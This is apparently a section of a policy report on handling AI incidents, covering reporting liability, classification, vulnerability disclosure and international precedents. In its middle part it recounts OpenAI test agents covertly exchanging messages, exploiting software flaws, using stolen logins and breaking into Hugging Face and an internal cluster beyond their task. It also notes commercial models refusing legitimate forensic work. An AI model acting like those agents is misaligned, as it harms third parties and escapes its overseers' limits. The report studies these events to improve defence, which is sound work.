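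On 12 November, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit, for at least the next 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents. The officials argued that the old standards for taking regulatory action might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, attributes this account to an official who spoke anonymously about a private meeting. A research programme at CSIS, a Washington think tank, also covered the recommendations, according to Newsroom America.

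The task force made a recommendation, and each agency has to decide whether to follow it. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article by the software company Emergent, therefore overstates the policy by calling it a 12-month safe harbour. A federal agency also can't stop a state attorney general or a victim from suing, so the November policy would not have protected OpenAI from the state attorneys general who wrote to it in August. A lab should not rely on the protection until the relevant agency has put it in writing.

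The case for protected reporting is that officials can't act on incidents they never hear about, and companies hear about them first. The best-known example is a confidential system run by NASA, which American pilots have used since the 1970s to report their own mistakes. NASA has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reports it within ten days. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Nobody knows how many of those would have been filed without the protection, but people have little reason to volunteer evidence against themselves without it.

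Critics object that such protection shields negligence. If a prompt report in July had given OpenAI immunity for missing the warning signs in May, the company would have had less reason to take the next warning seriously. Hugging Face might also have objected to bearing the costs of OpenAI's experiment.

The objection is right about immunity for the conduct itself, but a law can protect the report alone. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 does roughly this. Agencies generally cannot base enforcement on information they obtained solely from a company's report, courts cannot admit the report as evidence, and filing it does not waive legal privilege. Regulators can still bring a case if they get the facts elsewhere. The reporting duty was not yet in force, because the final rule was still waiting for White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands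 Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

The aviation system also excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. An AI scheme could exclude concealment, recklessness and repeated failures to fix the same fault. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours alongside rules on preserving data, independent investigations of serious incidents and follow-up on repairs. This combination is better than a safe harbour alone because companies would get protection in exchange for evidence that others can check.

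How much a company discloses also depends on who receives its reports. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that its positions on AI policy could lead some government bodies to target it selectively, including through investigations. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the federal AI standards centre, which helped write the ten practices, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that fears political treatment will tell the government as little as it can. Statutory protection would reassure it more than a recommendation that the same officials could withdraw.

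### When the government restricts the matter

Reporting an incident may create a new problem if an agency decides that the details are too sensitive for most people to know. Under Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, the US government can classify a company's discovery only if the government owns, produced or controls the information. Nuclear weapons design is an exception because the law restricts it no matter who works it out. The government can also place secrecy orders on patent applications.

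A lab's work can become classified through its dealings with the government. If an agency gives the lab classified information about which military systems share a software flaw, any document that combines this with the lab's own findings is classified too. A lab with a government contract may already have agreed to restrictions. Before the first classified briefing, the responder should therefore save a dated record of everything the lab knows. Otherwise the lab may have difficulty showing later which facts it had on its own and is free to discuss.

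To get access to classified information, a person needs a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the information. Some material requires extra approval. An agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor a person for a clearance, because individuals can't apply themselves. A company needs a separate clearance before it can store classified documents.

In 2024 and 2025 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, and a Secret one several months. That is useless for a response lasting two weeks, unless the expert was cleared beforehand. There are some faster routes:

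- An interim clearance can come within weeks, after the first checks. An interim Secret clearance does not cover communications security, the category for codes and the equipment that uses them.
- An agency can grant temporary access to someone whose investigation is unfinished, usually for a particular task and period.
- In an emergency, the head of an agency can approve telling someone who has no clearance at all. The order allows this only for an imminent threat to life or in defence of the homeland, and the agency must disclose as little as it can.

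Responders are most likely to need the emergency route, but it is also the one they are least likely to know about. It would suit a case where a virologist has to judge a suspicious genetic sequence the same afternoon. It is harder to use when the danger is serious but develops slowly, or when the threat is to money and data.

Foreign experts have fewer options, because only US citizens can hold a clearance. In rare cases, a foreigner with unusual expertise can get a limited authorisation, which goes no higher than Secret and again excludes communications security. These limits affect the labs' own staff as well as their advisers, so an engineer who trained the model could lose access to the investigation into it for not being a US citizen. Rahman reports that officials approved 219 people for skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. This is only a rough guide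 to the company's reliance on foreign staff, since it covers one type of visa and doesn't show who still works there.

In return, the lab lowers the risk of a leak. Suppose only five of the forty specialists have clearances. By the earlier calculation, admitting those five to a team of twenty for 14 days adds about 0.9 percentage points to the risk, compared with 7.1 for all forty, even if cleared people are no more discreet than anyone else. But the lab loses the other thirty-five specialists. The tradeoff is worthwhile if the five include the person who can solve the problem, but they hold clearances because of past government work, which may have nothing to do with this incident.

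Classification also makes it harder to correct mistakes. Outside investigators cannot publish their findings without the government's permission, even if the lab would allow it. Some specialists will decline access because certain agreements require them to submit their later writing for government review. The order forbids classifying information to conceal a violation of the law or prevent embarrassment. People with access can formally challenge a classification, but people without it usually can't tell that there is anything to challenge.

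### The cryptography findings

The labs faced a version of this problem in December 2026, though it did not involve a misbehaving system. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, and had told the US government. *The New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

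In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The statement did not announce a pause.

The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser objects to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

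History gives her argument some support. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography in secret in the early 1970s. American academics discovered them independently and published them within about four years. The gap could be much shorter now that several companies run similar AI systems. The leak formula leaves out the risk of independent discovery because it counts only the people who know a secret.

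There is also a case for secrecy. In the 1970s IBM and the NSA knew of a powerful method for attacking ciphers, and strengthened the US encryption standard against it without explaining why. Academics did not publish the method until about 1990, and for those 15 or so years the standard protected people who had never heard of the attack. If the new weaknesses affect systems that will take years to replace, publishing the methods now could be reckless.

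These examples concern withholding a finding, whereas pausing research also delays the repair. Cryptographers trust a new code only after many people have tried and failed to break it. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's contest for new encryption standards, had survived years of public review when two researchers in Belgium broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. A small team cleared by the NSA might have missed the flaw, and neither researcher would have been an obvious person to clear. European researchers also helped design several of the standards that NIST chose, so restricting the work to cleared Americans would exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem.

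By its own description, the NSA both collects foreign intelligence and protects American systems, which complicates its request. A weakness in a widely used code could help the agency collect intelligence until it is repaired. Nothing in the reported request shows that the agency wanted this, and preventing misuse is reason enough for caution. But a lab should ask which purpose a restriction serves, since an intelligence agency may want to keep its advantage even when a repair is ready.

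The companies' response seems the better starting point, which is to keep the methods secret, continue the research and restrict what the public models will help with. It does not settle how cryptographers outside the labs will be able to check the findings. One precedent is the voluntary system that a group of academics and NSA officials agreed on in 1981. Researchers could send papers to the agency before publication, and the agency could suggest changes but not impose them. A modern version would need short deadlines and some reviewers who do not work for the government.

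### What to settle beforehand

A lab should write down which reports it may have to file, what event starts the countdown to each deadline, and who can file without waiting for a meeting. A one-page form for the first notice will save more time than a long policy. The lab should also ask each likely recipient how it will store the report, who else will see it, and whether it will promise any protection in writing.

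The lab needs a roster of people who already have security clearances. Twelve to fifteen would be enough if they covered the likely subjects, with at least two people each for computer security, the behaviour of AI models, biology, cryptography and power networks. Some should be the lab's own engineers, and at least one should be a suitable independent reviewer. An agency has to agree to sponsor them, and someone must check the list twice a year, because clearances lapse when people change jobs. The lab should also know where the nearest secure room is and who can open it at night.

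Foreign and uncleared experts can still help if they are given an unclassified version of the problem. The executive order requires officials to mark which parts of a document are classified, so the responder can ask for those markings at the first briefing and write this version from the unclassified parts. A specialist often needs only the technical question. A cryptographer can test whether a repair is sound without knowing which government systems need it, much as the virologist could assess four sequences without knowing which model had ordered them. The lab and the agency should agree in advance on who approves the unclassified version, how quickly they must do so (ideally within 12 hours), and who decides if the lab and the agency disagree.

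They should also agree that no clearance is needed to stop an agent. The engineer on duty can shut it down first and find out afterwards which parts of the incident are secret.

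## Warning affected companies and rival labs

A report to a government may take weeks to lead to anything, but a company with somebody else's AI agent in its systems needs to hear within hours. The lab should first call whoever can stop any ongoing harm, usually the company whose systems the agent has entered. It should then call the supplier of any software the agent exploited, because the supplier's other customers use software with the same flaw. It should also warn rival labs the same day, since their models may be doing the same thing unnoticed.

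| Who | What they need | What the lab can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A company the agent entered | Times, server and account names to search for, which logins to cancel, and someone to call at any hour | How the lab trained the model |
| The owner of an account the agent used | Which account it was, and whether the agent only read things or also stored them there | The names of other victims |
| A software supplier | A full description of the flaw, a way to reproduce it, and whether anyone is exploiting it | The victims' names and most of the transcripts |
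| A rival lab | How the agents behaved, in what kind of test, and where to look first | The flaw itself, unless the rival runs the same software |

Rival labs can use a warning that contains very little detail. In August, OpenAI published that 93% of the test tasks its agents had discussed with one another came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Any lab could use this to decide which transcripts to read first, and it is of almost no use to an attacker. OpenAI may not have had the figure much earlier, but even advice to start with the tasks a lab's agents can't solve would have been useful in July. Anthropic, for one, searched its own transcripts that month and found three incidents.

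### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found the link

On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the company's research network. They traced it to a hacking test whose agents were exchanging messages, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in its software that the agents had used, and the tests resumed the next day. The prompt report did not stop the agents, because they then found a different flaw. They broke into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July and were active there until Monday.

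Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to a downloadable model on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company had told the police but did not know which model was behind the attack.

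OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert notified OpenAI of unusual use of internal accounts. By 17:37, its staff had begun to stop the tests but still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face just to have them cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

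### What earlier contact could have changed

A better conversation on 17 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, since the last significant attack on it was on 13 July. It might have helped OpenAI, because the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster there on 19 July. If Hugging Face had already found the server name in its records by 17 July, OpenAI could have learned it by asking a single question, but the public timeline does not show whether it had.

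A warning before 11 July could have done more, but the people who might have given it did not know enough. In May, agents in an unrelated training run found six exposed Hugging Face logins and used them to write to the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack. If someone had noticed and told Hugging Face, the company could have searched its public pages for other exposed logins. On 10 July an agent found 14 working ones in a public dataset. Cancelling them earlier would have closed the agents' first way in, though they might have found another. Hugging Face couldn't have repaired the flaws in its software that the agents exploited next, because nobody had discovered them yet.

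OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A phone call in that time might have prevented the break-in, if someone had understood the alert and known whom to call.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

OpenAI's report to JFrog followed a procedure that security researchers have used for decades. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the supplier privately, so that the supplier can prepare a repair before attackers hear of it. The usual steps are:

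1. The finder sends a description of the flaw, and a way to reproduce it, to the supplier's security contact.
2. The supplier acknowledges the report and checks that the flaw is real.
3. They agree on a publication date and keep the flaw under embargo until then.
4. If several suppliers have the same flaw, a neutral coordinator can find and inform them. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University.
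5. The supplier writes a repair, and the finder often tests it.
6. On the agreed date the supplier releases the repair with a public notice.
7. The finder publishes the technical details, sometimes a few weeks later so that customers have time to install the repair.

CERT/CC normally gives suppliers 45 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has traditionally allowed 90 days. If the supplier fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before giving details. It allows seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. A flaw that AI agents have exploited should also get seven days, even if those agents have stopped, because someone else's agents may find it too. OpenAI expects that many other developers will soon have models as capable as its own.

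A lab can announce an incident during an embargo if it does not name the affected product. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, but it did not name the software until 28 July. By then JFrog, the software's maker, had released a repaired version, whose notes listed eight flaws, according to Willison (2026).

An embargo usually depends on trust. If details get out early, whoever notices should tell the whole group immediately. The suppliers should then release whatever fix they have, even if it only switches off the affected feature, because waiting for the agreed date would keep the information only from defenders. The same response can be justified when someone else discovers the flaw. In 2014 the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, learned that two teams had independently found the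 flaw later called Heartbleed, and they released the fix that day.

The usual penalty for acting before an embargo ends is to get later notice next time. In 2017 the makers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, fixed a Wi-Fi flaw weeks before the embargo ended. The researcher who found the flaw had reluctantly agreed, but he said OpenBSD would get future warnings closer to the publication date.

### Meltdown and Spectre

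Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. They let a program read data it should not be able to see, such as another program's passwords. Google told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the companies involved eventually planned to publish on 9 January 2018. The news came out on 3 January, 216 days after Google's warning.

The companies that knew included the chip makers, Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology firms. Press reports said that Intel had also told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba. Intel did not tell the US government's cybersecurity officials until the flaws were public. Smaller cloud companies had to catch up in January on work their larger competitors had started months earlier. The developers of FreeBSD, another free operating system, heard only in late December.

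CERT/CC, the usual coordinator, learned of the flaws when everyone else did. In its first notice, it said that fully removing the problem required replacing the processor, which almost nobody could do. It soon changed its advice to installing updates. Briefing CERT/CC early would probably have prevented this mistake, and would have meant telling only a few more people, whose job is to keep such secrets.

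The secret came out early mainly because outsiders inferred it from public information. Developers of the Linux operating system work in public, and in late 2017 outsiders saw them rushing in a major change that would slow computers down. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's processors did not need the change, and his explanation gave a clue to where the flaw was. The news site The Register published an article on 2 January, and by the next day an outside researcher had built a working attack.

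As far as anyone knows, criminals did not use the flaws during those seven months, so the embargo achieved its main purpose. But even with the extra time, one of Intel's updates made some computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January the company told customers to stop installing it. Several research teams had discovered the flaws independently, which suggests that a much longer embargo would have been risky. A lab that asks for an embargo should have a public notice ready from the first week and check whether the repair work will reveal the secret.

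### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

An embargo covers a particular flaw, while AI labs also need a regular way to tell one another about dangerous behaviour. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about safety. The Forum has tested it with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

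- Flaws in AI models, such as ways around their safeguards.
- Threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including a model's ability to act on its own.

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving incident plans.

The July behaviour seems to fit the third category. But Hugging Face and JFrog were not in the test group, so OpenAI could not use the agreement to reach the two companies that most needed to hear from it. In May 2026, before the July intrusion, the Forum reported that the first year's sharing had led to concrete safety improvements, but it did not name any.

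The May brief also explains why the Forum separates sharing, reporting and response. Sharing is a continuing exchange in which everyone gives and receives information. Reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually required by law. OpenAI's messages to Hugging Face on 20 July were part of the response, and its notice to the EU was a report. A note to Google about what to look for would have been sharing.

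The Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. It also argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Its members have an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is probably right about near-misses, which companies can easily keep to themselves.

### Proposals for a wider system

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would do most for AI security. Better sharing of information and incidents ranked second. Gekker and colleagues propose a dedicated centre like those that banks, energy companies and hospitals already use to warn one another about cyberattacks. It could collect reports of incidents and near-misses, remove sensitive details and send out warnings quickly, even if they were incomplete. Major users of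 AI could join as well as labs, so the centre would reach companies that the Forum's agreement doesn't cover. It would also be an attractive target for thieves, so Gekker and colleagues want it to have strong security.

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, also argued for an AI "threat fusion center". The US government has done part of this. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July it set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software flaws that AI has found. That would help with a flaw like JFrog's, but a warning that models are misbehaving is a different kind of message. The Super Intelligence Force now coordinates the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure companies. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*,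 points out that CISA is not part of it.

The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would warn other AI companies and firms that make DNA, as well as government agencies, about a model's capabilities before the model has done any harm. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer learns during training that its model is unusually good at attacking critical infrastructure. The government and the developer then use the model to find and repair weaknesses before an adversary builds a similar model.

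This gives defenders extra time only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. After OpenAI's announcement everybody knew, so the defenders' remaining advantage was that outsiders could not use the most capable model.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) borrows from banking regulation and adds that the people who act on a report should be independent of the lab that sent it. Mehta proposes standing groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. In these groups, government evaluators and outside experts would work with staff from several labs, and the lab staff would step aside from cases involving their own employer.

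An independent view would have been useful in June, when OpenAI's own staff judged that the test could continue. A committee is too slow to decide whether to stop an agent, but it would be better at judging whether other labs should stop similar tests. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot because the two US agencies that would run the scheme lack the power to demand reports.

Until a centre exists, a lab needs its own list of security contacts who will answer at night. It should cover the other leading labs, the lab's main suppliers and the companies whose sites its agents are most likely to visit.

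### Four obstacles and what to do about them

Competition law makes lawyers nervous about warning rivals, because companies that exchange information can use it to fix prices or restrict supply. US authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to cause competition problems, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 explicitly exempts it. But the act was due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). It had already lapsed for about six weeks in 2025. Expiry would not make warnings illegal, but it would remove the exemption that reassures lawyers. Even while in force, the act may not cover warnings about a model that deceives its developer without attacking any computer.

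Gekker and colleagues suggest clear rules for participants and possibly new legal safe harbours. A lab can write the rules now. Its warnings should contain no prices, customers or release dates, and each lab should decide for itself what to do next. Agreeing with another lab to delay products carries a much bigger legal risk than warning it about a danger.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a warning rarely needs to include them. Mehta proposes a standard form for recording where the lab was using the model, what the evidence is and how secure the system was. The lab can fill it in without describing how it trained the model.

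A rival could gain an advantage by learning from a warning that something is possible. The Forum's limits on use address this, but nobody can easily check what a researcher does with an idea. A rival could also collect everyone else's warnings and send none. To discourage this, Gekker and colleagues suggest charging membership fees and making some benefits depend on contributions. Those conditions should not apply to urgent warnings, since the public would suffer if an uncooperative lab's agents escaped next. Members could reserve the slower, more detailed analysis for those who contribute.

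Fear of blame may be the hardest obstacle to remove. A victim who receives a warning learns whom to sue, and 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its public announcement. Leaving out the lab's name can help with reports of near-misses, but a victim has to know who is warning it, and there are so few leading labs that the others might guess which one was involved. According to EconoTimes, the federal task force's discussions on 12 November also covered infrastructure companies that report AI-powered attacks, but produced no new legal protection for them.

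The lab can reduce its risk by giving the facts without speculating about fault. Staying silent may not protect it, because the victim may find the lab's name in its own logs, as Hugging Face did. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. That is a publicity statement, but it suggests that early contact need not make the victim hostile.

### A first warning

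A lab can send a warning within hours if its lawyers have approved a template in advance. A message to an affected company might read:

> AI agents from a test at our company may have entered your systems since 09:00 UTC on 10 July. We have ended the test but can't yet confirm that every agent has stopped. Please search your logs for the server and account names below, cancel the two logins we describe, and keep all logs since 1 July. We don't know how the agents got in or what they took. Have you seen anything that might be connected? You may share this within your company and with your security firm. You can call us at any hour on the number on our website. We will update you by 18:00 UTC.

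The message identifies each login by its owner and last few characters, so that it doesn't spread a working password. The lab lists the number on its website because a stranger asking a company to cancel logins sounds like a fraud. The liaison officer should telephone before sending anything in writing, because in July the agents obtained logins for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and might have been able to read a warning there.

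The supplier's version replaces the log search with instructions for reproducing the flaw, and goes to its security contact in encrypted form. The version for rival labs can be shorter:

> During a hacking test, our agents entered another company's systems without being told to. Please check whether your agents are exchanging messages they shouldn't be able to, or using logins you didn't give them. Start with tasks that none of your models has solved. If you find anything similar, pause the test and call us.

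## Working with scientists and governments abroad

An AI agent can break into a server abroad as easily as one nearby, and the person best able to explain its behaviour may also live abroad. Outbreaks of new diseases have given scientists the most experience of working across borders. In 2003, laboratories that normally competed shared unpublished results every day and identified the cause of a new disease in a month.

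### The SARS laboratories

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia, killed 774 of 8,098 known patients in 2002 and 2003 (Drosten, Doerr and colleagues, 2004, *SARS Molecular Detection External Quality Assurance*). When the WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003, nobody knew what caused the disease. That weekend, WHO staff telephoned leading laboratories, and every one agreed to help. The resulting network started on 17 March with 11 laboratories in nine countries. Its members included government laboratories in Atlanta, Winnipeg and Tokyo, the Pasteur Institute in Paris, and university groups in Rotterdam and Hong Kong.

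The network's members agreed to use one another's data only to advance the joint project. They needed a laboratory's permission to share its results outside the network. They spoke by telephone every day and posted microscope pictures, genetic sequences and test instructions on a private website. Several laboratories could analyse samples from the same patient in parallel and compare results immediately (WHO, 2003). The network also kept its data separate from governments' official case counts so that a laboratory result would not contradict a country's figures.

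The first evidence pointed to the wrong virus. On 18 March, laboratories in Germany and Hong Kong reported signs of a paramyxovirus, a family that includes measles, and the Hong Kong group suspected human metapneumovirus, another member of the family. The Rotterdam laboratory had discovered metapneumovirus, so it sent a car to Frankfurt overnight to collect samples and sent test kits to Singapore and Hong Kong. By 21 March it had found no metapneumovirus in the Frankfurt samples. Later that day, the University of Hong Kong emailed the others that it had isolated a different virus from two patients, and by 23 March the Atlanta laboratory had confirmed it was a coronavirus.

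Some patients still tested positive for metapneumovirus, so the Rotterdam group infected monkeys with each virus separately and with both together. The coronavirus alone caused the full disease. The WHO announced this on 16 April in *Coronavirus never before seen in humans is the cause of SARS* (2003) and gave joint credit to all the laboratories, which by then numbered 13.

The network may not have been essential to discovering the virus. *SARS, the First Pandemic of the 21st Century* (LeDuc and Barry, 2004) notes that laboratories in Hong Kong, Germany and Atlanta isolated it at almost the same time, so one of them would probably have found it anyway. The network was more clearly useful for checking, because a laboratory working alone could have spent weeks developing a test for metapneumovirus.

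The network's confidentiality rules mainly protected scientists from losing credit for their work. They did not keep the findings secret for long, since the Atlanta laboratory told the press about the coronavirus on 24 March. The network is therefore good evidence that competitors will share unfinished work, but it provides little evidence about whether they could keep a dangerous secret.

### China's secrecy about SARS

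The first known case of SARS occurred in Foshan, in Guangdong province, China, on 16 November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until mid-February 2003, when it described about 300 cases and five deaths and said the disease was coming under control, according to the National Academies' *Learning from SARS* (2004).

Secrecy also kept the news from local hospitals. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, an expert report on the disease reached the provincial health bureau on 27 January, marked "top secret". For three days, nobody with the authority to open it was available. By the time the bureau sent hospitals a bulletin, many of their staff had left for the Chinese New Year. On 21 February, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangzhou travelled to Hong Kong and infected other guests at his hotel, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

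The concealment continued in Beijing. In early April, the health ministry acknowledged 12 cases in the capital, but the retired military surgeon Jiang Yanyong told journalists that one hospital had 60. On 20 April, the government removed the health minister and the city's mayor and raised Beijing's official count from 37 to 339.

Chinese scientists may have lost an early chance to identify the virus. *Science* reported that researchers at a military institute in Beijing had seen a coronavirus before the WHO's network did. They held back partly because a senior scientist had already blamed chlamydia, a type of bacteria. A Beijing laboratory in the network was still reporting chlamydia in April.

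The economists Jong-Wha Lee and Warwick McKibbin estimated that SARS cost the world economy about $40 billion in 2003, but nobody has estimated how much of that was due to secrecy. The epidemiologists Jacco Wallinga and Peter Teunis calculated from the outbreaks in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada that introducing control measures a week later would have nearly tripled the number of cases. Their model does not cover the earlier months of silence in Guangdong, but it suggests that even a few days' warning would have been valuable.

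### The first weeks of COVID-19

In early 2020, Chinese laboratories identified a new virus much faster than in 2003, but the government again restricted what they could say.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A commercial laboratory in Guangzhou tells a Wuhan hospital that a patient has a new coronavirus |
| 28 December | A researcher in Beijing submits a nearly complete genome to GenBank, a public database in the US, which does not publish it because technical details are missing |
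| 31 December | Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia |
| 1 January 2020 | A provincial official tells a sequencing company to stop testing samples and destroy them, according to the Chinese magazine *Caixin* |
| 3 January | The National Health Commission forbids laboratories to publish without permission and tells them to hand over or destroy their samples |
| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai completes the genome and warns the authorities |
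| 11 January | The virologist Edward Holmes posts the genome online with Zhang's agreement |
| 12 January | Officials close Zhang's laboratory for "rectification", and China shares genomes from government laboratories with the WHO |
| 13 January | The WHO publishes a German group's test, and the US company Moderna and government scientists settle the design of a vaccine |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people |
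| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |

Chinese officials later said they had ordered the destruction of samples for biosafety, because some laboratories were not equipped to hold a dangerous virus. Biosafety is a good reason to restrict samples but a poor one to withhold the genome, which let scientists abroad develop tests and vaccines without handling the virus. The Associated Press found that three government laboratories had decoded the genome before Zhang's team released it. WHO officials were complaining privately about the lack of data while praising China in public.

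Releasing the genome on 28 December would have brought the vaccine forward by two weeks at most. The delay in confirming that the virus spread between people probably did more harm. Researchers at the University of Southampton estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its restrictions a week earlier. Applying this estimate to the delay assumes that officials would have acted on the information if they had shared it sooner.

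### Britain's secret advisers

A government can also keep the names of its scientific advisers secret. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) began meeting about COVID-19 in January 2020, but for months the government would not name its members. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told Parliament that security officials had recommended this to protect members and shield them from lobbying.

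Outside scientists objected that they could not tell which kinds of expertise were missing. The secrecy also hid the fact that the prime minister's political adviser, Dominic Cummings, had attended meetings, until *The Guardian* revealed it on 24 April. A former chief scientific adviser, David King, set up a rival group that met in public. The government published most of the names on 4 May and began releasing minutes at the end of that month. The worry about the advisers' safety was reasonable, because several later received threats.

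The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic has criticised the advice system in two reports. In July 2024 it found that groupthink had often undermined the advice the government used to plan for a pandemic, and that advisers had too little freedom to dissent. In November 2025 it recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly and including representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These findings concern who gave advice and how freely they could disagree, so they do not show whether publishing the experts' names sooner would have changed any decision.

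A lab that brings in foreign experts can keep the evidence confidential and still publish the experts' names and fields. Anyone at personal risk could be listed without a name, for example as "a virologist from a European university". Specialists elsewhere could then point out missing expertise, for example that nobody on the list understands hospital networks.

### Confidential reports to the WHO

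When SARS appeared, governments were legally required to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever to the WHO. The International Health Regulations of 2005 replaced this list with a broader duty. A government has 48 hours to assess an event that may be serious and 24 more to report it if it might be an international emergency. It must report even a single case of four diseases, including SARS and smallpox. It must report any other event that meets at least two of four criteria: the effects are serious, the event is unusual, it could spread abroad, or other countries might restrict travel or trade.

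A government may fear that its neighbours will close their borders, so the regulations let it report in confidence. Under Article 11, the WHO can use the report to assess the danger and offer help, but generally can't pass it to other countries until one of these conditions applies:

- The WHO has declared an international emergency.
- Evidence confirms that the disease has spread across borders.
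- Control measures are unlikely to work, or the country cannot carry them out.
- Other countries need to take measures immediately.

The WHO must consult the government concerned before sharing information about an event, but does not need its consent. It can also inform the public once news of the event is out and people need a reliable account. In its data-sharing policy, WHO (2016) added that it would anonymise patients' data and tell affected countries before disclosing anything.

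The WHO can also ask a government to confirm reports from the news and other unofficial sources. It did this on 1 January 2020, and China replied two days later, although the regulations set a 24-hour limit for a first reply. In 2021 an independent panel recommended that the WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval. Governments did not adopt this when they amended the regulations in 2024.

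No international body has similar powers over AI incidents, but a lab could write the same rule into its agreements with foreign AI institutes. The lab would report incidents in confidence, and the institute could warn others if agents have reached another country, containment is failing, or someone has to act at once. The lab could ask for an hour's notice but could not block the warning.

### Chernobyl and the nuclear conventions

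On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet Union announced the accident almost three days later, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The first requires a government to act if an accident releases radiation that could matter to another country. The government must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then supply any information that would help them limit the harm, such as the likely cause, the materials released and the weather. It can mark some of this information as confidential.

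The second convention covers assistance. A country asks for the help it needs and normally keeps overall control of the work on its territory. Both sides must protect any confidential information they encounter and use it only for the emergency. Unless the two countries agree otherwise, the country receiving help gives up most legal claims against its helpers. An AI lab could offer similar terms to a foreign specialist who worries about being sued for bad advice given in a hurry.

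The notification convention depends on governments admitting to accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and the evidence pointed to a nuclear plant in Russia's southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility, and no government reported an accident. The amounts were too small to harm people in Europe. Other countries could at least tell from the cloud that something had happened, whereas an AI incident might leave no trace outside the companies involved.

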